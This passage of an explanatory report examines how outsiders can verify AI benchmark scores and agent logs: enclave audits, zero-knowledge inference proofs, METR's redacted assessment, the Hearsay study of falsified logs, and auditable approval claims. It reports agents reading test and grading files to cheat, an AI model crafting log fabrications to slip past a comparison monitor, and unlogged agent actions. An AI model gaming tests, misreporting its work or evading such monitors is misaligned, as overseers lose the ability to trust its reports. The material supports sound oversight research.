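If an outsider repeats a developer's test under the same conditions and gets nearly the same score, the developer probably described the test accurately and did not publish an extreme result. But one rerun cannot rule out modest selection. In the first section's example of an agent with uneven results on 89 tasks, scores from single runs vary by luck with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so two honestly reported scores can easily be 7 points apart. Publishing the best of five runs adds only 3.3 points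 on average, which a single rerun would usually fail to detect.

Agreement between two tests doesn't rule out errors they share. Two testers who use the leaking USACO harness will both get scores that are too high, and two who use the original grading for Generalist will both get scores that are too low. If the model was trained on the answers, it can still reproduce them when the outsider tests it. If both testers use the same faulty grader, they will also reject the same correct answers.

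Disagreement between scores is just as easy to misread. Epoch AI's score of 10% for o3 did not show that OpenAI's 25% was false, because the model and the conditions had changed. Opus 4.5's scores of 42% and 78% were both accurate for the harnesses that produced them.

An outsider can learn more by first repeating the developer's test exactly, then changing one part at a time. The repeat checks whether the developer reported its result fairly. Switching to a second harness shows how much the result depends on the first, and a separately written grader can expose scoring errors. New tasks of about the same difficulty can reveal whether the agent relied on leaked answers.

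## Attestable Audits: checking a score when the model is private

Outsiders could check HAL's scores because they had access to the models and the saved trajectories. But often the developer keeps its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) private, and the tester keeps its questions private. With a semi-private test set, the developer's servers still receive the questions, and the tester cannot tell which model answered. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run the test without either side having to trust the other.

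### A test inside a sealed computer

The design uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a region of a computer that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps all other software out. A test of a secret model on 500 secret questions would go as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. A secure chip calculates a hash, or digest, of the software to identify its exact version. The chip then signs the hash and the public half of the new key. This signed statement is an attestation.
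2. The developer and the tester both check the attestation. The developer encrypts the model so that only this enclave can open it, and the tester does the same with the questions and the grading program.
3. The enclave decrypts the files and calculates one hash for the model and another for the test.
4. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that code from either side cannot interfere with the enclave's own records, and outputs a single overall score.
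5. The chip signs a second attestation, which ties the score to the two hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The tester never receives the weights, and the developer never receives the questions.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for a live enclave. The attestation's signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificates, its software hash must match a trusted reference, and it must include a random number that the verifier has just sent, which stops anyone from replaying an old attestation. A published score reports a finished test, so it doesn't need the random number. The verifier can get the reference hash independently by rebuilding the enclave's software from its published source code.

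Readers also need to check that the signature covers the score. Schnabl and colleagues write that it does, but in their pseudocode it covers only the hashes of the model and the test. In a system built that way, a dishonest operator could attach any score to a valid signature.

A hash identifies a secret file without describing it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate design with almost the same name, points out that a verifier learns only that "something with this digest" is running. People who have not seen the test must take the word of the tester, or of a regulator who approved the test, that the hash belongs to 500 serious questions rather than one easy one.

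### What the prototype ran

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Amazon's enclaves had limited memory and could not use graphics chips, which normally run language models, so the team compressed the model to four bits per weight and ran it on ordinary processors. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic chat messages.

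| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, no enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Compressed model, no enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| 16-bit model, graphics chip | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from working without a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of running on a graphics chip, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Their prices imply about 48 times for the enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, an agent would need 15 hours to write 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the graphics chip.

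The compressed model run in the enclave was 7.5 points less accurate than the 16-bit model, partly because it gave more answers in the wrong format. A developer that attested the compressed model's score but sold the full model would be reporting a score for a different system. The design includes an optional attestation that the compressed model came from the full one, but this does not show that the two perform equally well.

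Schnabl and colleagues estimate that graphics chips with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times. The largest models need several chips, which such an enclave could not span in 2025. Imamura's October 2026 paper describes how a company could have its private model's weights scored on newer chips, but the working prototype only checks Python scripts for security problems.

Neither project tested an agent. An agent benchmark would also need to run the harness and the task containers inside the enclave or similar ones. Any website the agent visited would still be outside these enclaves.

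### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers used in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to benchmark scores. For each question x, the developer publishes

(x, f(x), π, H(W))

where f(x) is the model's answer, W stands for the secret weights and H(W) is their hash. The proof π shows that a model whose weights have that hash gives that answer. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the answers with the answer key and calculate the score. If the developer wants to keep the answers private, a further proof can cover the grading.

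These proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip maker, because a false proof is practically impossible to construct on any machine. They can also keep a model secret from a tester. Unlike an enclave, however, they cannot keep a held-out test secret from the developer, who has to see the questions to run the model.

A customer who doubts a reply can also challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights matching the published hash. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of requests, 30 random challenges would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of detecting it.

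In 2024, the computing resources required limited the method to very small models. South and colleagues demonstrated it on models ranging from simple regressions to a version of the language model nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters (weights). One nanoGPT proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. Each proof covered a single token, so proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would take more than three days.

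### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than running a language model normally, and infeasible for large models. Several groups have since reported much faster systems. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable announced one in August, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and early results from a single graphics chip. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 1,855 tokens a minute when several machines share the work.

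The largest advance came in November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that each reply came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. On one graphics chip, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds.

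This makes it practical to prove a question-and-answer benchmark on a large model. For a test of 500 questions at 1,024 tokens each, one chip could prove all the replies in about 78 minutes, and a verifier could check them in under two and a half hours. Proving every reply of a commercial service would still be very expensive, because FlashProve needs about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary use does.

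Agent benchmarks would take much longer. If each of the 445 runs in an official Terminal-Bench submission involved a million tokens, one chip would need about 47 days. A model that uses more parameters per token would probably take even longer, so routine proofs for the largest models may still be impractical.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that checks random parts of the calculation. On Llama-2-7B, this cut the time from minutes to milliseconds, but a false result has some chance of going undetected.

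FlashProve is also not fully verified. Its developers used the proof language Lean to prove the protocol's properties, but they do not guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Both methods can show that a named program produced a particular score, or particular answers, on a named test, but the test may still be poor. As South and colleagues acknowledge, a proof of an evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If HAL had run its USACO harness inside an enclave, the attestation would have been valid even though the harness gave the model 107 of the solutions. A model that had memorized SWE-bench's answers during training could also get a valid attestation for its score.

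A proof that covers only the model's replies leaves even more of an agent benchmark unchecked. When ForgeCode's harness put a downloaded solution in the notes file, the model did generate its replies from that input, so a zero-knowledge proof of those replies would have passed every check. Running the harness inside an enclave would establish which harness ran, but someone would still have to read its code to find the leak.

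Imamura warns that a developer may also "run many audits and disclose only favourable ones". The compressed Llama model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% over three runs, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model chooses words. If all three runs had taken place in enclaves, the developer could have published only the 52.6% result, with a valid attestation.

Discarded runs are easier to count when the test is secret. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each enclave starts empty, so the tester must upload the questions for every run and can report the number of runs. With a public benchmark, a developer can repeat the test alone until it gets a score it likes. Imamura recommends that people who rely on these attestations state in advance which test configuration they require. They would also need to require a fixed number of runs and publication of every result.

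An attested score does not show which model customers receive. An attestation for the o3 preview would have been accurate, but OpenAI later released a different model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that test results may no longer apply once a developer modifies the model.

Schnabl and colleagues add a step to deal with this. The customer's requests go to an enclave that retrieves the published attestation, runs only a model with the matching hash, and signs each reply. FlashProve could similarly link the benchmarked model to the one customers use if the developer used the same commitment for both. Either method would have revealed the change to o3 without a statement from OpenAI. But both work only if the developer serves customers this way, and a signed benchmark score alone is not evidence that it does.

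### Trust in the chip and its host

Attestation also relies on the company that makes the secure hardware. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, they can forge attestations for tests that never ran. Researchers have published attacks that do this with inexpensive equipment and physical access to the machine. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party host the enclave, because a developer that owns the machine has the opportunity and a reason to cheat.

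Amazon supplied the enclave technology for Schnabl and colleagues' prototype and also ran the machines. The researchers suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But this puts the model and the questions on every system, so one broken enclave is enough to leak them.

When a manufacturer discovers a flaw, it can revoke the affected version, and attestations made with that version stop passing the check. The developer then has to rerun the test on repaired hardware, which may be impossible if the developer no longer has the model.

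### A human assessor with private evidence

Some claims about AI companies cannot be measured by a score on a fixed test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

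METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main calculation, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

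Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that the report was redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

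METR could notice a misleading public statement, but an attestation cannot detect one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An enclave could have certified the 1.97 calculation, but not whether the public wording represented it fairly.

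METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An assessor that depends on a company for access has some reason to avoid criticising it, so this disagreement is modest evidence of METR's independence.

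Readers can check whether METR's conclusions follow from the published evidence and how much the estimate changes under different assumptions, but they cannot examine the redacted evidence or find out whether another assessor would interpret it the same way. This matters most for judgements such as METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which METR calls substantially uncertain. METR could publish hashes of the documents it read. If Anthropic released those documents once they were no longer commercially sensitive, readers could then confirm that they were the ones METR had used.

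## The Hearsay experiment: whether an agent's log can be checked

Outsiders caught Pilot and ForgeCode on Terminal-Bench by reading their trajectories, which came from the agents' own harnesses. If Pilot's harness had left out the steps in which the agent opened the test files, the logs would have looked clean. Developers who call their logs verifiable or tamper-proof often mean that they seal them with a hash chain or a signature. A seal can show that nobody has altered the entries (integrity), but not that the harness recorded everything (completeness).

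In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters in practice. They made a harness write false logs, and they edited copies of genuine logs. They then tested whether a seal, a careful reader or a separate record would reveal the falsification.

### A hash chain with three entries

Suppose a harness records three entries while an agent repairs some login code:

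1. The agent edits the code.
2. The agent runs the tests, and one fails.
3. The agent reports that it has finished.

For each entry, the harness calculates a hash, a short code that comes out completely different if even one character of the text changes. Each hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2 + h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3 + h₂)

Here H is the hash function and + joins two texts. If someone later changes "one fails" to "all pass", entry 2 no longer matches h₂. Replacing h₂ with a new hash doesn't hide the edit, because the harness calculated h₃ from the old h₂, so h₃ no longer matches.

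The chain gives no protection if the harness never records the failed test. The harness then links the final report directly to the edit, and the two-entry chain passes every check.

Someone who controls the whole log can also change entry 2 and recalculate both h₂ and h₃, which makes the forged chain as consistent as the original. This change can be detected only if somebody else holds a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls, acknowledges this limit of its own hash-chained log. A checkpoint of the original h₃ would expose the change because the forged chain ends in a different hash, but it would not reveal the test that the harness never recorded.

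### Signatures, Merkle trees and public anchoring

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. If the harness signs h₃, an intruder without the key cannot forge a new chain, but the harness still can because it has the key.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the integrity of agent logs on a scale from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. A log can get the top grade even if the harness both writes and signs every entry. The paper measures missing actions separately, so a reader needs both that result and the integrity grade.

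A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one entry without seeing the whole log. With four entries, the recorder calculates their hashes a, b, c and d, then the hash of each pair, H(a + b) and H(c + d), and then the hash of those two, called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the recorder supplies that entry along with d and H(a + b). The outsider can then recalculate the root and compare it with the known one. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a proof for a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. But Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can rebuild the entire tree.

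*Agent Flight Recorder* combines these methods and adds public anchoring, which puts the checkpoint where the agent's operator cannot change it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, chain the entries and group them into batches, typically of 100. For batch t, the recorder calculates a Merkle root M and joins it to the previous batch's result:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ + Rₜ₋₁)

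It then publishes R, which is only 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain (a shared record that no single company controls). Deleting a batch leaves a gap because the next value of R depends on that batch.

The team attacked 10,000-entry logs at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table shows how many attacks each set of protections detected.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchoring |
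|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different people different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught these changes because it covers the hashes of all the entries in a batch. A chain alone cannot reveal a complete rebuild, so the attackers who edited or deleted entries evidently did not recalculate the later hashes. Only the anchored values can expose an attacker who rebuilds everything, and they protect only the batches already published. At one action per second, a batch of 100 leaves entries exposed for up to 100 seconds.

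Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries costs $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They base this on measured transaction sizes and assumed prices. Companies that already trust the same neutral party can use a timestamping service instead, so the blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

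Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, the published value is still a valid checkpoint of a log that lacks the action. Zhao (2026) proves more generally in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that omitting an action changes neither the signed entries nor a checkpoint made from them. Running the recorder on attested hardware could make it harder to bypass, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave that for future work.

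### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false logs

Most agent software lacks even these protections. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept at most ordinary session files, which the software might rewrite or delete in normal use. The other three kept an audit log that the software only added to, and one had a checksum that the software calculated itself.

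A Claude model made these judgements and had to cite a file and line for each one. A DeepSeek model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other one partial credit, so it also found no log that met the standard. People re-judged only the one disputed verdict, and they sided with the Claude model. When two people reviewed 33 of the Claude model's other judgements about the same frameworks, they agreed with 26 (79%), just below the 80% the team had required in advance. The audit also left out Claude Code, whose source code is not public. But its result is consistent with a survey of agent-logging approaches by Nian and colleagues, which found only two with any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

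The team then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made the harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement, which the model never wrote, that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs. This was predictable, because a hash chain covers whatever the harness writes. An auditor who relied on the chain would have accepted all 28 logs.

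### Missing tool calls in SWE-agent's logs

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues gave fourteen coding tasks to five harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Eight of the tasks recreated real software failures, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. Each harness ran every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4, and three of the harnesses also ran every task twice with GPT-5.5.

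With GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's logs were missing some tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model to send a single call, but logged neither the original reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained a setting it didn't accept. Of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent, 37 (9%) were missing from the logs: 21 because the reply contained multiple calls, 14 because of a rejected setting, and two for unknown reasons.

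The harness refused these replies, so the logs left out actions the model attempted, not changes it made to files. These omissions still matter in a search for cheating, because CAISI found that models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded, and SWE-agent's log would not include an attempt made in a refused reply.

The problem depends on the model as well as the harness. The team's automated comparison caught 15 of the 19 incomplete logs from GPT-5.5. It found misleading logs in 12 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with DeepSeek V4 and in 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. Across 365 unaltered logs from all five harnesses, it found 33 misleading ones, 31 of them from SWE-agent. It found no misleading logs from mini-swe-agent, the harness used for the SWE-bench Pro comparison of public and commercial tasks.

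### What a careful reader notices

Logs are useful for finding what went wrong in a run. Three AI models correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of the runs when given the log, the failing test's output and the final code changes, but in at most 17% when given only the final code.

Readers were much worse at noticing false entries. Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. Each AI model judged the originals and the altered copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also judged them, with three people assigned to each log and the majority deciding.

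The last column of the table applies these results to a set of logs in which one in ten is false. Out of 1,000 logs, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 49 of the 100 false ones and 47 of the 900 genuine ones, so about half of its warnings would be correct.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Genuine logs flagged | Correct warnings if one log in ten is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% |
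| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine logs as altered. The detection rates apply to careful alterations, which the team revised until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Cruder changes would be easier to notice, and newer models might detect more of the careful ones.

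Reading a log more carefully is unlikely to reveal an omission that leaves no trace. The team asked Claude whether logs from aider were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 genuine logs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek flagged more of the genuine logs than of the incomplete ones.

When the team asked whether the logs were faithful, Claude flagged all 14 that contained the invented statement about tests. When the team asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time. An AI judge that grades trajectories is usually in the second situation, because it is asked to describe or assess the run, not to doubt the log.

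The models also overestimated how many of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words. They put the share at 87% to 96%, but by the team's fixed rules, it was 41% to 69%.

### How a second writer works

A second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of what the agent did. A harness can write anything in its log, but it still has to send messages to the model and run commands on the computer, so Dai and colleagues recorded both.

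All messages between the harness and the model passed through a separate program that saved each request and reply. On the computer, the second writer logged every process that started and every file that changed. These records formed a ledger that the harness could not edit, with its own hash chain and a public timestamp on the latest entry. Another small program copied the harness's log as it grew, so that later edits to that log could be detected.

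A program then splits the log and the ledger into units and looks for matching text. Each unit is a piece of model text, the contents of a tool call or a tool's output. A unit found only in the ledger is an omission. The team discovered SWE-agent's missing calls this way, because the ledger contained the refused reply and the refusal. A unit found only in the log is an invention or a rewrite, such as the statement that aider's tests had passed.

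The comparison must exempt text that a harness legitimately logs without sending it to the model. For example, when an agent submits its work or runs out of time, the harness may log the last tool output without sending it back. The exemptions depend on where a unit appears in the log, not on its wording, so a harness cannot avoid detection by choosing certain phrases.

### How many alterations the comparison found

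The table gives the results in test order. In the second test, the program could also see the unaltered copy of each log, so the team could not measure false alarms.

| Test | Alterations found | Genuine logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifying its log as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Logs on which the team developed the rules | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| Held-out logs from DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 |
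| Logs from GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the held-out test, the program read one unfamiliar log at a time, as an auditor would. It found 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. But it also flagged 37 of the 115 genuine logs when it used only the exemptions the team had named beforehand. Most of these ended with a tool output that the harness had never sent back to the model. After the team extended the exemption to more log formats, the program flagged only one genuine log. That figure is too favourable, because the team wrote some of the exemptions after reading these logs.

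The GPT-5.5 test is the best evidence for the method, because Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 genuine logs. It also flagged all 199 genuine logs from the last two single-log tests when the team compared them with ledgers from different runs, so the rules were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

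The program raised no false alarms in 84 genuine logs, but if the logs were independent, a true false-alarm rate of 3.5% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The logs come from repeated runs of the same fourteen tasks, so they are not fully independent and the uncertainty is somewhat larger. The program also reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 logs. Dai and colleagues rightly don't count these as false alarms, because SWE-agent had left out the calls. But an auditor would still have to investigate all 15 to find out that nobody had meant to deceive.

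The team later added cline and opencode under the same rules. The scoring program found 52 of 56 alterations for these two agents, but only after the team corrected how it read opencode's database. The version registered in advance found three of opencode's eight omissions, and the corrected version found all eight.

### Deliberate attempts to fool it

A real cheater might know the rules, so the team gave them to a DeepSeek model, along with the ledger, and asked it to add one fabrication that the program would miss to each of 100 logs. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and all passed because the program checked only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger.

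A stricter version lets each ledger entry match only one log entry. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 inventions in the second half of the test, even though the attacker knew about the repair. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine cline logs that the original version had passed.

A harness can also pass the same false result to both the model and the log. In 14 runs, the team had the harness change any failing test output to a pass before it reached either of them. The model's messages then contained the false result, so the ledger's record of those messages matched the log. But the second writer had also recorded each process's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. Tests failed in 11 of the runs, and the exit codes revealed the false result in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

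### What the ledger misses

Exempting the last tool output from the comparison removes false alarms, but it also lets alterations there go undetected. One of the two alterations that the program missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output. The exit code could reveal a false test result, but not a change to other details in the output. The comparison also skips the instructions that the harness writes for the model, because no outside party can confirm what they should be.

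A ledger of processes and changed files is also fairly coarse. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records more detail by monitoring every request the agent's programs make to the operating system, along with their network traffic. If an agent runs a script that reads a private key and uploads it, the harness's log may contain only the command that started the script. AgentSpy also records which file the script read and which host it contacted.

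Bühler and colleagues used AgentSpy to monitor an agent on 77 tasks from SkillsBench, running each task three times. Among tasks the agent passed all three times, they found that it read the benchmark's grading files in 7% of cases and did things unrelated to the task in 18%. Neither behavior could be detected from the scores alone. Monitoring did not significantly slow the agent down. However, it can show only that a program contacted an outside service, not what the service then did.

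The Hearsay tasks lasted at most seven minutes, whereas current agents can work for many hours. Harnesses summarise or shorten the conversation during long runs, so the comparison would probably need more exemptions, and each one could hide a false entry. Longer runs would also take more storage. The ledger needs only 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checks, but the team's version took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the second writer saved each version.

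### Who keeps the second record

Dai and colleagues assumed that the ledger's operator was honest, since a dishonest operator could rewrite both records to match.

The researchers also retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the comparison gave the same results whether it used the ledger or OpenAI's copies. For cline and opencode, OpenAI returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls (73%), though all of those matched too. The provider's copies cover only the model's messages, so an operator could still falsify the record of processes and files.

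This check works when one company runs the agent and another provides the model. When OpenAI tests its own model for a launch table, it does both, so its stored copies are not independent evidence.

For a benchmark score, the benchmark's owner is a better second writer. Terminal-Bench's maintainers, for example, could route the model's messages through their own server and record commands in containers they control, instead of relying on the submitter's harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's software already does part of this by recording model calls outside the harness.

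## An email agent's approval claim: when logs settle it

An independent record helps only if it covers what the developer claimed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a firm that uses an AI agent to send documents and states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor could collect all of the firm's logs and still be unable to check this claim, because it doesn't define approval, give a period or identify the records that would settle it. Zhao and colleagues invented the firm and its records for teaching and did not run an agent.

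### The claim in four parts

The agent is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents. Three systems keep records of this work. The agent writes its own log. An authorization server, run by another team, issues permissions called grants and records who approved them. A mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, records each delivery and calculates a hash of each attachment, so an auditor can tell whether two records refer to the same file.

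Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict and if the auditor can obtain the records it names.

| Part | The firm's statement | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | Policy P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an email, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
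| Actions and period | "Every external email", with no dates | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | None | The agent's log, the authorization server's grant log and the gateway's delivery log |
| Decision rule | None | The conditions for each of three verdicts, given below |

Under P-7, one grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

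The method comes from accounting, where auditors ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence before they accept certain kinds of work. A claim like "our agent is safe" fails this check before anyone reads a log.

Unlike the original, the rewritten claim covers only emails with attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an unapproved email without violating P-7. A customer who hears that a claim passed an audit should check whether the firm advertises the same claim.

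### Three verdicts

The verdict is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records cover every email in scope and that every email complied with the policy. It is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one email in scope violated the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

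Suppose a complete gateway log shows that the agent sent 40 emails with attachments in March. If the grant log contains a matching earlier approval for each one, the claim is supported. If 39 match and a complete grant log has no approval for the fortieth, the claim is contradicted. If the firm has lost the part of the grant log that would cover the fortieth, the claim is undecidable.

In earlier work, Zhao, Nian and colleagues judged one action at a time, so an auditor did not have to show that the records were complete. To check a claim about every email, an auditor also has to show that no email is missing from the records.

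### What each set of records settles

Zhao and colleagues consider five sets of evidence. The first contains only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The settings show what the agent could do but don't record what it sent, so the March claim is undecidable from them alone.

In the next set, all three logs agree about an email from 4 March. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for this recipient and attachment. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway logged its delivery, with the same hash, a second after that. This email complied with P-7, but that doesn't support the March claim, because the auditor still has to match every other delivery.

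On 6 March, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez's account in the chat interface but no reference to a grant. The authorization server's log has no grant that covers the email. If that log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, the email violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim.

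Alvarez may well have clicked "confirm" and meant to send the file. If so, a person approved the email in the everyday sense, and the firm's original statement is true of it. The email still violates P-7 because that policy requires a grant. The requirement is sensible because the agent's own software recorded the confirmation, and the auditor has no independent evidence that anyone clicked.

For another email, the agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Someone may have approved a grant that nobody can now find, so this email is undecidable. Losing the log is a fault in the firm's record-keeping, but it doesn't prove that the email violated P-7.

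In the last set, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for this email, but P-7 applies only if the agent sent it, so the email is undecidable. The auditor could settle this if the gateway also recorded which program sent each message.

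### Why the agent's own log cannot support the claim

However many compliant emails the agent's log contains, the log alone cannot support the March claim. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logged both. The claim is true.
2. Now suppose the agent also sent a third email that nobody had approved, and left it out of the log. The claim is false, but the log is identical.
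3. An auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both situations.
4. "Supported" would be wrong if the third email exists, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it doesn't. Only "undecidable" is safe in both.

Zhao and colleagues call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. They prove that a sound rule can never return "supported" if an agent could always have committed another violation without changing the independent records the rule reads.

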